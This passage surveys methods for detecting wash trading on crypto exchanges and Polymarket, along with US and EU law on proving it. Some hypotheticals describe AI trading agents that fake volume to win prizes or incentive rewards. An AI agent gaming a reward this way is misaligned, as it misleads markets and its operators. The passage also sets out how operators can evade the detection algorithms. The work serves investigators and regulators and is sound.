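In *Competition and Product Quality*, Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2021) added two measures based on activity in each ten-minute interval. Trading volume in honest markets tends to be lognormal, meaning its logarithms form a bell curve. One measure is the largest gap between the actual distribution of volume and a lognormal one. If the gap is 0.05, the share of intervals below any given volume is within five percentage points of the lognormal prediction.

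Their other new measure counts structural breaks, or lasting shifts in the level of activity. If an operator runs a wash-trading script, volume may jump to a new level and stay there until the script stops. The algorithm uses medians to find the breaks, so it doesn't count a brief burst of trading. In an example from the appendices to Amiram and colleagues' published paper, it found four breaks in a month of trading between bitcoin and the token OmiseGo on the exchange OKX, and did not count a short spike.

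They also changed the Benford test, replacing chi-square with the average gap between the observed and expected shares of each digit. Evenly spread digits have an average gap of six percentage points whether there are a thousand trades or a million.

They combined the measures into a single score because each one detects a different anomaly. The published version, *Trading Volume Manipulation and Competition Among Centralized Crypto Exchanges*, uses only the Benford and break measures. The score can rank exchanges, but it doesn't estimate how much of their volume is fake. Some of the rankings are surprising. Coinbase, which is licensed, scores almost the same as Binance, which is not. Bitfinex looks cleaner than either, although Cong and colleagues found that its bitcoin and XRP trades didn't follow Benford's law. The two studies used different data, but an investigator's conclusion about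 Bitfinex could depend on which one they had read.

The best evidence that the measures respond to real faking comes from China's 2017 ban on crypto exchanges. In the 2021 version, Amiram and colleagues found that suspicious volume fell sharply at exchanges that moved from China to stricter jurisdictions. They also found more suspicious volume in coins that many exchanges competed to trade. Exchanges with suspicious volume became more popular over the next three months but less popular over a year, so the faking may have worked only for a while.

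### A test against known self-matches

To find out whether any of these measures work, researchers need trades they already know to be fake. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, came close to having such trades by using leaked account records from Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. Among 5.5 million trades between June 2011 and May 2013, they found 115,275 in which the same account was on both sides. They treated these self-matches as wash trades and ran each test on them and on the remaining trades.

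| Measure | Expected in honest trading | Self-matches | Other trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford chi-square | Below 15.5 | 69.71 | 7.91 |
| Gap from lognormal, volume | Small | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gap from lognormal, number of trades | Small | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Breaks per month, log of volume | Few | 7.32 | 0 |
| Breaks per month, log of number of trades | Few | 21.96 | 1.18 |
| Tail exponent, least squares | 1 to 2 | 1.883 | 2.674 |
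| Tail exponent, Hill estimator | 1 to 2 | 1.580 | 2.054 |

The Benford, lognormal and break measures all differed in the expected direction, although the difference in breaks was significant only when Aloosh and Li took logarithms first. Clustering took more work, because the test failed for both groups when they used the same round sizes as Cong and colleagues. It failed because the price of bitcoin had ranged from about $1 to $400, and trades from a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin to more than 34,000. A multiple of 0.1 is a round size for someone buying one bitcoin but not for someone buying 300.

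They then divided the trades by size and chose suitable round numbers for each group. Ordinary trades now clustered at those numbers in every comparison, while self-matches showed no significant clustering in 11 of 12. But they could see from the account records which round numbers worked, and an investigator with only public data would have to choose them without that check.

The tail test gave the opposite of the expected result. Self-matches, but not the other trades, had exponents in the range that is supposed to indicate honest trading. Cong and colleagues suggest that wash trades at the time were mostly small, or that bitcoin's volatile price distorted the result.

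A simpler explanation may be that Aloosh and Li reported a different exponent. The range of 1 to 2 applies to the exponent α defined above, which describes the share of trades larger than x. Their formula for the Hill estimator gives an exponent that describes how common trades of about size x are, and this exponent is always higher by one. Their least-squares fit uses the same kind of data, and they don't mention subtracting one from either result. If the figures need this correction, the test worked, because the other trades move into the honest range, at 1.674 and 1.054, and the self-matches fall below it, at 0.883 and 0.580. Until someone settles the point, tail exponents are weak evidence for or against wash trading.

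Aloosh and Li's check was easier than a real investigation because they tested self-matches separately from other trades, whereas an outsider sees them mixed together. Self-matches were only 2.1% of trades on Mt. Gox, too few to noticeably change the pattern of digits across all trades, so an exchange with this much wash trading would probably pass the test.

They also tried a harder task, finding the ten-minute periods that contained self-matches using only public information. Since self-matches added to the number of trades and were often tiny, they built an index that rises when trades are more numerous and smaller than in the preceding day. It did better than chance, and about as well as indices based on Benford's law, rounding and the lognormal curve. They suggest that regulators could use it to decide which periods to examine first. A version based on hourly volumes and prices, which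 are easier to obtain, was much less accurate.

The labels were imperfect too. One person could open several Mt. Gox accounts with different email addresses, so some of the "other trades" may have been wash trades. Some self-matches may also have been accidents, because they came mostly from frequent traders, who were probably using bots.

Checks like this are rare because exchanges keep account records private. This one was possible only because hackers leaked the records when Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014. Aloosh and Li knew of no other such data available to researchers. Mt. Gox had few competitors for most of the period, so it had less reason than the exchanges of 2019 to inflate its volume, and wash trades there may have looked different.

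The results support some of the methods, but not any particular cut-off. The volume of self-matches on Mt. Gox had a lognormal gap of 0.14. In an earlier study by Amiram and colleagues, Binance had the smallest gap, at 0.15. By that measure, a list containing only self-matches would have looked like the most honest exchange in their sample.

### Many trades, little volume

Some rankings reward the number of trades, which an operator can raise cheaply by making many tiny ones. *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek et al., 2026) compares the exchange Bitget with Binance, KuCoin and Kraken from April to June 2025 and reports a possible case of this on Bitget. On 21 May, the number of bitcoin and ether trades there jumped and then stayed high, without a matching rise in volume or price movements.

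The number of seconds with a bitcoin trade in an average minute rose from about 12 before the jump to more than 55 afterwards. The average bitcoin trade shrank from 0.0078 to 0.0024 bitcoin, and the average ether trade from 0.66 to 0.027 ether. When Zwydak and colleagues removed the smallest trades from the data, quiet periods reappeared.

They used several measures of complexity to study the change. In ordinary markets, minutes with more trades usually have more volume and larger price movements, and exchanges tend to be busy at the same time. After 21 May, the number of bitcoin and ether trades on Bitget had almost no link to volume, price movements or activity on other exchanges. Its correlation with the number of trades on other exchanges fell from between about 0.4 and 0.6 to nearly zero. Approximate entropy, which is higher when short sequences are less predictable, rose sharply. Ordinary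 trading also comes in bursts over many timescales, and its small and large fluctuations behave differently, but the new trade counts looked more like random noise.

A simple graph of trades per minute is enough to show the jump. The complexity measures also show that the extra trades had little to do with the rest of the market. XRP trades on Bitget didn't change in the same way, so the jump probably didn't come from a new method of recording trades across the whole exchange. But Zwydak and colleagues don't treat the pattern as proof of wash trading. They say that changes in trading algorithms, order splitting or the supply of quotes could also be responsible. An honest market maker's agent might produce a similar pattern if it began to trade tiny amounts every second.

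### What a list of trades leaves out

None of these tests can show whether an individual trade is fake. In the earlier example, $80 million of the exchange's $100 million of volume was fake. A detector that flagged every unrounded trade would catch all of the fake volume, but it would also flag $14 million of the $20 million of genuine volume, a false alarm rate of 70%.

The tests also cannot identify accounts or prove intent, because the list of trade sizes includes neither. Ten unrelated traders and ten agents run by one operator could produce identical lists, and an accidental self-match looks the same in the list as a deliberate wash trade.

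Passing the tests doesn't prove that an exchange is free of wash trading, either. Cong and colleagues thought wash traders would find it difficult to pass all three of their tests without extensive coordination, though they warned that traders could learn from the research. But a script that copied its trade sizes from Coinbase's public list of trades would probably pass all three.

The tests have helped identify which exchanges deserve suspicion. According to Cong and colleagues, CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko stopped ranking exchanges by volume alone, partly in response to their research. But to accuse a particular trader, an investigator needs to know which accounts traded with each other.

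## Tracing who trades with whom

Blockchain records show which accounts traded with each other, so an investigator can use them to flag particular trades and groups of accounts.

### Self-matches and loops

The simplest test is to look for self-matches, trades in which the same account is both buyer and seller. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* found many of them on IDEX and EtherDelta. An exchange can easily block self-matches, but an operator can get round the block just as easily by opening a second account.

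The study's main method therefore looks for loops of trades. For each token, it draws an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade, finds groups in which you can follow the arrows from any account to any other, and keeps the groups that appear unusually often. Within each group, it then searches a fixed period for a set of trades that changes each account's holdings by no more than 1% of the average trade size.

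Suppose agent 1 sells 100 tokens to agent 2, agent 2 sells them to agent 3, and agent 3 sells 99.5 back to agent 1. Agent 1 ends up half a token short and agent 3 has half a token extra. The method allows a difference of about one token, so it flags all three trades. If a stranger buys the tokens from agent 3 instead, agent 1 is 100 tokens short, so the method flags nothing.

More than 30% of the tokens on each exchange had some wash trading, and wash trades made up almost all the trading in about 10% of the tokens on EtherDelta. Most of the wash trading involved only one or two accounts. According to the study, these figures are lower bounds.

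### Operators with thousands of accounts

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in questions such as whether a team will win a championship. A Yes share pays a dollar if the answer is yes, and a No share pays a dollar if it is no. If one account buys a Yes share for 2 cents and another buys a No share for 98 cents, the exchange uses their dollar to create both shares. An operator who controls both accounts takes no risk, because one of the two shares will pay back the dollar. The operator can then have the accounts sell the shares to each other any number of times.

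During the period studied, Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't check users' identities, and many users hoped for an airdrop. Polymarket also reported volume as the number of shares traded, with a dollar sign added. A trade of a million shares at a tenth of a cent each was worth $1,000 but was reported as $1 million.

In November 2024, accounts named MAY20, MAY175 and MAY176 traded in a market on the Republican candidate's winning margin in Pennsylvania. MAY175 bought 7,291 No shares, and MAY20 took the matching Yes shares. MAY175 and MAY176 then passed the No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, which added about 656,000 shares to the market's volume with less than $15,000 of capital. The trading stopped when an outsider's order matched MAY176's order before MAY175's did, leaving both accounts with No shares.

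Other operators used more accounts and less regular patterns. In a market on the Denver Nuggets, one account bought about 15,500 shares, then sold 14,986 to a second account and the remaining 514 to a third. Those two accounts also resold their shares in uneven portions. About 1,200 accounts traded like this for five days.

The loop method misses much of this activity. Many accounts formed a particular loop only once, so a search for unusually frequent groups misses them. Accounts also may not return to their original positions if a sequence starts with a purchase from an outsider or if an outsider interrupts it.

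### Scoring accounts by their counterparties

Sirolly and colleagues start from the observation that wash traders rarely keep what they buy and mostly trade with other accounts that don't either. Honest market makers also don't keep what they buy, but they trade with all kinds of traders.

Each account first gets a starting score, x0, which is the fraction of its trading volume, counted in shares, that took place in markets where it closed its position at least once. An account closes its position when it gets rid of at least 99.5% of the largest position it has held since it last closed. For example, an account starts at 0.8 if it did 80% of its trading in markets where it closed its position and the rest in markets where it kept its shares to the end.

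The algorithm then repeatedly updates the scores with the rule

x ← ½(x0 + Bx)

For each account, Bx is the average of its counterparties' current scores, weighted by the number of shares it traded with each. The account's new score is halfway between this average and its starting score, which stays fixed.

In a toy example, two colluding accounts trade only with each other and always close their positions. Both start with a score of 1, and their scores stay at 1 because each account's only counterparty also scores 1. A market maker starts at 0.9. Its customers trade only with it, and they start at 0 because they buy and hold.

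| Round | Colluding accounts | Market maker | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.338 |
| Final | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The final scores satisfy both equations because 0.6 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.3 is halfway between 0 and 0.6. Sirolly and colleagues prove that the scores always converge to a single solution. On Polymarket, they converged in 12 rounds.

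The updates provably never change the average score, weighted by volume. The market maker and its customers, for example, average 0.45 before and after. The updates therefore only move scores from some accounts to others, and they raise the scores of accounts whose counterparties also close their positions. On Polymarket, the average was 0.747, which means that most trading took place in markets where the account closed its position, so flagging every account that did so would have been useless.

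Last, the method chooses a threshold for each market and flags a trade only if both accounts score at least that high. It tries thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99 and looks for the one with the least spillover. Spillover is the share of the volume involving at least one suspected account in which the other account is not suspected. If it exceeds 10% at every threshold, the method flags nothing in that market. In the Pennsylvania market, the method chose a threshold of about 0.915, with spillover of 2.2%. This identified five of the 453 accounts, including the three MAY accounts, and their trades with one another made up 56.8% of the volume.

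### A quarter of the volume

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares. It flagged 24.2% of those shares. The weekly percentage flagged began to rise in July 2024, peaked near 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October 2025.

Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other politics markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. More than 90% of markets had no wash trading by this measure. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, the method flagged 98.5% of the volume. That market was Polymarket's fifth largest by number of shares, but traders paid only $2.6 million for its 326.5 million shares.

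The flagged share depends on the threshold. A single threshold of 0.99 for every market would give 18%, and 0.9 would give 29.2%. Even 18% is large, but the exact figure of 24.2% is less certain.

Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, quotes Sirolly as saying that peaks in wash trading were more likely to be linked to rumours about a new token than to news. This fits the theory that people fake activity when they expect a reward. The researchers didn't suggest that Polymarket was responsible. They couldn't tell whether the decline in detected wash trading in 2025 came from a crackdown by Polymarket or from wash traders learning to avoid this kind of detection.

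### How reliable is the estimate?

Nobody has a list of which Polymarket trades were fake, so Sirolly and colleagues compared their algorithm's results with other evidence. The most convincing evidence comes from direct transfers of money between accounts, which the algorithm doesn't use. An account named fengchu sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. By following transfers, the researchers found a network of 1,028 accounts that had traded $407 million, almost all in sports markets, and together lost only $511. In one week of October 2024, the network accounted for 70% of the money traded in sports markets. The algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trading volume within the network.

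The algorithm did less well on a group called TwoTrade, whose members traded in triangles. One account bought shares and sold them to a second, which cancelled them against a third account's opposite shares. Some triangles were never completed, which left accounts with open positions and lowered the whole group's scores. The algorithm flagged only 8.7% of the group's internal volume, while the loop method flagged 72.2%. Across Polymarket, however, the loop method found only 26.5% of the volume that the algorithm flagged, while the algorithm found 80.5% of what the loop method flagged. These figures imply that the loop method flagged about 8% of all volume.

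The algorithm ignores timing and prices, but accounts with high scores also looked suspicious on both. Among accounts that closed any positions, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute of opening them, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. Prices typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing for 96% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers.

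Some of the other checks are partly circular. The researchers found many of their test groups by starting with suspicious accounts and adding others that mostly traded with them, a pattern close to the one the algorithm looks for. They also chose two of the algorithm's settings partly by looking at which trades it flagged in graphs of example markets.

None of this gives a false alarm rate, because nobody knows for certain which accounts were honest. The best evidence that the rate is low is that the method flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If it often mistook honest traders for wash traders, it should have flagged some then too.

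Sirolly and colleagues' method may also miss wash trading in the largest markets. It flagged nothing in Polymarket's markets on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win, because no threshold kept spillover below 10%, so the result doesn't show that those markets were clean. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, attributed about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market to wash trading. Chaos Labs hadn't published its report, so that figure is hard to check.

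AI agents could make false alarms much more common. Suppose every trader in a market is an honest market-making agent with a starting score of 0.9. They trade only with one another, so their scores stay at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9 or lower, spillover is zero because there is no one else to trade with, and the method flags every trade. The method can distinguish market makers from wash traders only if market makers also serve customers who buy and hold.

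The starting score also makes little sense for services, because an agent that buys a market summary has no position to close. Sirolly and colleagues suggest other starting scores that might work better in some markets, such as one based on how close in time an account and its counterparties' accounts were opened.

### Other estimates for Polymarket

Other researchers have published very different figures. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) used the same network method to remove wash trades before studying what prices predict. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used a simpler screen before studying returns on bets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) counted only the most direct patterns.

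| Study | Trades covered | What it flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | All markets, November 2022 to October 2025 | Accounts that close positions and trade mostly with one another | 24.2% of shares traded |
| Fan and colleagues | Selected markets up to September 2026, mainly on geopolitical conflicts | The same, with scores based only on these markets | 13.8% of shares traded |
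| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Markets with two outcomes, November 2022 to March 2026 | Buyers with very few counterparties | 3.9% of money paid |
| Dubach | 600 markets, February to March 2026 | Self-matches, and pairs of accounts that swap roles within about four minutes | Median of 0.97% per market |

Dubach's rule is much narrower than the network method. It flags a trade if the same account is on both sides, or if two accounts trade twice in quick succession and swap which one posts the order and which one accepts it. Traders can avoid the rule by passing shares through a third account, so Dubach calls the result a lower bound. However, the rule could also flag trades between two honest market makers that repeatedly trade with each other in a busy market.

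The median adds to the difference because it gives large and small markets equal weight. The network method flagged nothing in more than 90% of markets, so its own median would be zero. A typical market can have almost no wash trading while a few heavily faked ones account for a quarter of the exchange's volume. The highest share Dubach found in any market was 22.2%.

Fan and colleagues' 13.8% is close to the 12% that Sirolly and colleagues found in politics markets, so the choice of markets may explain much of the gap. The scores also differ in how much of an account's history they use. Sirolly and colleagues use all of it to reduce false alarms, because two unrelated accounts might happen to trade with each other in one quiet market but are unlikely to do so in every market they use. Scores based on selected markets lose some of that protection.

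Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measure how concentrated each buyer's trading is by squaring the share of its volume with each counterparty and adding up the squares. They exclude the buyer's purchases if the total is at least 0.5. In the ten-agent ring, each agent buys from one neighbour and sells the same amount to another, so its total is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which just meets the threshold. If each agent instead spread its trades evenly across the other nine, its total would be about 0.11 and none of the ten agents' purchases would be excluded.

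This screen excluded purchases by 17.7% of accounts, but those purchases made up only 3.9% of the money paid. Many of those accounts may belong to honest beginners, since an account with a single trade against one counterparty scores 1. The 3.9% figure also gives little weight to trades in shares that cost a fraction of a cent, which make up much of the wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues found.

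### Memecoins

Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, used account data to look for wash trading in 707 memecoins, which are tokens based on internet jokes and trends. The price of each coin had more than doubled between October 2024 and January 2025. They first picked out days on which a coin's volume rose by more than 500% while its price moved by less than 5%. This gave 3,264 suspicious cases in 377 coins.

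They then applied three tests to the accounts behind each case. The first looks for accounts whose purchases and sales of the coin in a day were within 2% of each other. The second requires at least 99% of the day's volume to come from accounts that both bought and sold. The third looks for accounts that took part on every day of detected wash trading in the same coin. A total of 1,014 cases met at least one of these tests, in 282 of the 707 coins (about 40%). Half of these cases involved a single account.

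The study's headline figure is much higher, at 82.6%, but it also counts coins with a few very large holders and coins whose price someone had pushed up with small purchases, neither of which is wash trading.

Even the 40% figure depends heavily on the test for equal buying and selling, which was the only evidence in about three-quarters of the cases. Many memecoins trade through liquidity pools, shared funds that buy and sell at a price set by a formula. An account that buys from a pool and later sells back to it takes some risk in between, and an honest trading bot may do this all day. Requiring a sudden jump in volume at a stable price makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mongardini and Mei also didn't run the tests on coins with ordinary returns, so the results can't show that wash trading made prices rise.

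### When fakers trade with outsiders

Wash traders can try to hide by mixing in ordinary trades. On Polymarket, a group of 514 accounts with names such as Mazric and Therzia did this and also left a few shares unsold each time. Sometimes two members took opposite sides of a bet and held their shares to the end, so one made a large profit and the other lost the same amount. The average member gained or lost about $17,000, but the group made only $1,347 overall. These tactics worked against the loop method, which flagged only 5.7% of the volume traded between members. The network method flagged 94.4% of it, because members still traded almost entirely with each other.

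More trading with outsiders would have worked better. Suppose colluding accounts start at 1 and do a share s of their trading with outsiders, whose scores are 0.3, and the rest among themselves. Their scores settle at

x = (1 + 0.3s)/(1 + s)

The score falls slowly as the accounts trade more with outsiders. It is still about 0.94 when 10% of their trading is with outsiders, and it reaches the lowest threshold of 0.8 only at 40%. Spillover rises much faster because an internal trade counts towards the trading of two members and an outside trade towards only one. If s is the share of the accounts' trading that is with outsiders, spillover is 2s/(1 + s). It passes 10% when s is about 5.3%, and the method then flags nothing in that market.

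One large group on Polymarket shows a similar effect. About 15% of its volume involved outsiders, and the method flagged only 56% of the trading among its members. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would still catch the colluding accounts in the example as long as less than about a sixth of their trading was with outsiders, but it would remove the check on spillover.

Trading with outsiders can be cheap. In a market on whether the San Jose Sharks would win the Stanley Cup, 3,866 accounts bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5 cents, trading with 12 apparent market makers. An account that traded a million shares, 5.3% of them with outsiders at these prices, would lose less than $30.

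The 3,866 accounts could have traded with market makers instead of one another. Sirolly and colleagues' method generally doesn't flag such trades. If the market makers are independent, these aren't wash trades, because ownership changes. They are still fake activity if the accounts belong to one operator who only wants to raise a count.

Operators can also avoid detection without involving outsiders. An account named monasa sold about 12,000 shares to three accounts at a time and bought them back, repeating this 280 times in a few hours. It always kept at least 3,000 shares during these trades. About 95% of its group's volume was internal, yet the method flagged none of it. Sirolly and colleagues cite this as an example of keeping a reserve to avoid closing a position. But monasa eventually sold its reserve too, so the reserve may not fully explain why the method missed the group.

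Other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened, can still link them. All 1,811 accounts that traded with monasa were opened within 18 minutes of one another. Shared funding can also link accounts, though it is weaker evidence when the accounts belong to AI agents.

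## What regulators can see and must prove

Linking a group of accounts to one operator doesn't prove that the operator broke the law. Some laws also require proof of why the accounts traded with each other, which a list of trades doesn't contain.

### What the laws say

Section 4c(a) of the US Commodity Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Prohibited transactions*, explicitly bans wash sales in futures, commodity options and swaps. It also bans fictitious sales and trades that cause a false price to be reported. Even offering to enter into such a trade is illegal, so an order can break the law even if it is never matched.

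The ban on wash sales doesn't mention intent, although the same section later describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel". Read literally, the ban could therefore cover accidental wash sales. In practice, the CFTC and the courts require proof that the trader meant to avoid a genuine market transaction, but they can infer this from the trades. Repeatedly buying and selling the same contract for the same account, at the same price and within seconds, is evidence of intent.

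For shares and other securities, section 9(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act does require that the trader acted to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading or of the market for the security. The section covers trades that don't change who stands to gain or lose from the security. It also covers orders that a trader enters knowing that a matching order, similar in size, price and timing, has arrived or soon will. The matching order can come from somebody else, so the section applies to collusion too.

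This test applies more easily to trading for a leaderboard prize than to trading for rebates. An operator who wants a prize for high volume needs the marketplace to believe the volume is real, so winning depends on the false appearance. A trader who matches his own orders to collect maker rebates, as the SEC alleged Gu did, earns them even if nobody looks at the volume. He could argue that any false appearance was a side effect, although the SEC can also use broader antifraud laws.

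Private investors can sue over violations of section 9 only if somebody took part wilfully and the trades affected the price at which the investors bought or sold. If agents trade a share in a circle at a steady price, it may be hard to find an investor who can sue.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects (EUR-Lex, 2024). Under Article 12(1)(a), a trade or order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Intent isn't part of that definition. To use the regulation's exception, a trader must show both a legitimate reason and compliance with an "accepted market practice", one that a national regulator has formally approved. Other parts of Article 12 do consider what people knew. For example, spreading false information is manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

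A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize serious market manipulation only when it is intentional. Without proof of intent, the same trades could therefore lead to an administrative fine but not necessarily a prison sentence. The United Kingdom kept a nearly identical definition of manipulation when it left the EU.

None of these three laws would cover the ten agents that sold one another market summaries, because a summary isn't a security, a future or any other financial instrument. Their operator could still face a fraud case for collecting a prize with fake sales. If the agents had sold one another a token instead, whether a law applied would depend on the type of token and the country. The EU has a similar ban for crypto-assets in a separate regulation, while US agencies and courts have spent years arguing about which tokens are securities.

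### When a firm's algorithms trade with each other

FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* also bars US brokers from publicly reporting a trade unless they believe it was genuine. This created a problem for firms whose own algorithms sometimes traded with each other. FINRA first proposed to call these trades "wash sales", although the SEC's notice on the proposal described them as having no manipulative motive. The final version, which took effect in August 2014, calls them "self-trades", which FINRA defines as unintentional.

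FINRA accepts trades between a firm's unrelated algorithms, but the firm must have policies reasonably designed to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or related ones. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the smallest unit that the firm's internal controls treat separately.

If a firm has one agent trading shares for its index desk and another for its options desk, with separate controls for each desk, FINRA will usually accept occasional trades between them. If both agents work for the same desk and trade with each other every day, the firm needs to address the trades.

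This presumption that algorithms are related depends on how the firm is organised, not on how the algorithms work. When people wrote separate strategies for separate desks, algorithms on different desks usually worked differently. But two desks could now give their decisions to copies of the same AI model and still count as separate, while two very different models on one desk would be presumed to be related.

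Futures exchanges make similar allowances. Under CME Group's rules, two accounts with the same owner can trade with each other by coincidence if independent people made the decisions and neither knew about the other's order. Many exchanges also offer self-match prevention. A firm puts the same code on all its orders, and if two orders with that code are about to trade, the exchange cancels one or both. This prevents accidental self-trades, but wash traders can leave the code off or use a different one for each account. An operator who doesn't use self-match prevention and keeps trading with itself will have a harder time arguing that the trades were accidental.

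A firm's accidental trades with itself can also become a legal problem when it reports them as ordinary volume. In 2021 the CFTC ordered Coinbase to pay $6.5 million over conduct on the company's own exchange. Coinbase had run two trading programs, Hedger and Replicator, which had different purposes but sometimes traded with each other, and it included those trades in the data it published. The CFTC called this reckless false reporting. It also held Coinbase liable for wash trades by a former employee, who it found had deliberately matched buy and sell orders for six weeks in 2016.

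### From an alert to a case

Regulators can often see who is behind an order, which the outside researchers in the previous two sections could not. The US Consolidated Audit Trail was designed to follow each order for shares or listed options from the broker to the exchange, through any changes, to a trade or cancellation. It gives each customer an identifier that stays the same across brokers, so a regulator can find out that two accounts at different firms belong to one person. It doesn't cover futures or ordinary crypto trading.

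In the EU, investment firms report their trades to regulators. Each report includes a code for the client and, if the firm itself decided to make the trade, a code for the person or algorithm responsible. Exchanges and brokers must also report suspicious orders and trades. Regulators could use these records to build a case from an alert.

Suppose an operator runs two agents through a broker in Dublin, and the agents trade the same 100 shares back and forth 40 times in an hour on an exchange in Paris. The exchange's detector raises an alert. Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, the exchange must tell the French regulator without delay about trades that could be manipulation. The duty also covers cancelled orders, so the exchange could report the agents even if some of their orders never matched.

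The broker has its own duty to look for suspicious trades. Once it has a reasonable suspicion, it must report the trades to the Irish regulator, which must pass the report to the French one immediately. The broker's report may be more useful than the exchange's, because the broker knows where the money in both accounts came from and may have a record of what the operator asked the agents to do.

The French regulator can now check whether the two accounts have the same owner, whether they traded elsewhere, and whether the trades gave other investors a false impression of demand. It can also ask the operator for an explanation. If the accounts belong to unrelated customers, the case may end there. If they belong to the operator, the regulator could seek a fine under the effects test, while a criminal prosecutor would also look for messages or instructions that show the operator's intent.

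Customer identifiers are tied to the named account holder, who may not be the person who controls the account, as the SEC alleged in the Gu case. Algorithm codes cover only decisions made inside the reporting firm, so an agent that a customer runs at home may not have one. Someone who moves a stablecoin between two private wallets may not deal with a broker or exchange that has to report anything.

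### The FBI creates a token

In the NexFundAI case, investigators got evidence of intent directly from the people who sold the fake volume. Kaiko's *Data Reveals Wash Trading on Crypto Markets* (2024) describes how the FBI set up a crypto company and issued a token, NexFundAI, in May 2024 to bait firms that called themselves market makers but sold fake volume to the creators of new tokens.

On 9 October 2024, prosecutors announced charges against three of these firms, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, and their employees. Prosecutors charged 18 people and entities in these and related cases, including another market maker, Gotbit, its chief executive and two directors. In 2019, Gotbit's chief executive had openly described the business as helping crypto projects "fake it until they make it".

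Kaiko, a company that sells crypto market data, then examined the token's public records. The token traded in a single pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the blockchain. The issuer had sent tokens to a wallet controlled by one of the market makers, and that wallet had divided them among dozens of other wallets, which traded in the pool.

Kaiko looked for three signs of wash trading:

- **Shared starting times.** Of the 485 wallets, 138 (28%) received their first ever funds in the same block as at least five others. Kaiko also gives the number as 148, but only 138 matches its percentage.
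- **Balanced volume.** The total amounts bought and sold in the pool each day were nearly equal.
- **Identical trades.** Some wallets made trades of exactly the same size at the same time over a month. Two of them had never sent each other anything, but both had received funds from a third wallet, which had in turn received money through Railgun, a service that hides the source of payments.

These signs are fairly convincing for an obscure token with little reason to attract outside traders. They would be much less convincing in a market full of honest AI agents, where customers with copies of the same trading agent might place identical orders. Shared starting times and balanced volume could also come from wallet companies and market makers. Kaiko knew about the charges before it searched the data, so we can't tell from its results how often the same signs would lead an investigator to an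 honest trader.

The people involved removed most of this doubt when they explained to the FBI what they did and why. One of them said, "That's how we do market making on Uniswap." Statements like this could connect the trades to particular people and prove why they made them, while the blockchain could only link the wallets and show how they traded.

Kaiko's analysis of another token, PEPE, shows how much harder wash trading is to prove without such statements. On 3 July 2024, traders on the exchange HTX placed 4,200 orders to buy or sell exactly one million PEPE. The volume was high compared with the amount that traders could buy or sell without moving the price much, and it didn't follow the trend on other exchanges. But HTX doesn't publish the accounts behind its trades, so Kaiko could only call this possible wash trading. It notes that zero-fee promotions can also produce unusually high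 volume.

Some of the cases have ended in convictions. CLS Global pleaded guilty, and in 2025 a federal court in Boston ordered it to pay about $428,000 and barred it for three years from crypto markets open to US investors. Gotbit and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, also pleaded guilty. He received eight months in prison, and the company gave up about $23 million in cryptocurrency.

The FBI could collect these admissions because the firms were looking for customers. An operator that uses ten agents to win a prize for itself does not need to advertise or explain the plan to anyone, so its instructions to the agents may be the closest thing to an admission.

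### Three operators and their agents

Suppose three operators each have two agents that trade the same share with each other. The first operator told its agents to fake volume. The second told its agents only to earn as much as possible from an incentive programme. The third gave its agents ordinary market-making tasks, and they matched each other's orders by accident.

The first case is the easiest because the instruction is direct evidence of the operator's purpose. The trades would probably violate both section 9(a)(1) and the EU regulation, and trades in futures would also violate the Commodity Exchange Act. A company that only supplied a general AI model would have a much better defence than one that sold the agents as a service for faking volume, which is roughly what prosecutors accused the NexFundAI firms of selling.

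The second operator can say that it never considered wash trading. If the agents' logs include a plan to trade with each other, that helps explain the trades, but it doesn't prove what the operator intended. Whether the operator read the logs matters much more. An operator who sees that all the volume is circular, and leaves the agents running to collect the reward, can no longer rely on the vague instruction as a defense.

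In the EU, the second operator could be liable even without having read the logs, because the test in Article 12(1)(a) depends on the signals the trades sent. Earning a reward might explain the trades, but it wouldn't make them an accepted market practice.

One view is that the operator of an agent like this should answer for it as an employer would. The Risk Desk (2016), a trade newsletter, quotes a 1986 appeals court decision, *Rosenthal & Co. v. CFTC*, which held that the Commodity Exchange Act makes employers and other principals strictly liable for their agents. A firm can therefore be liable for an employee's violation even if it did nothing wrong itself. The CFTC used the same principle against Coinbase.

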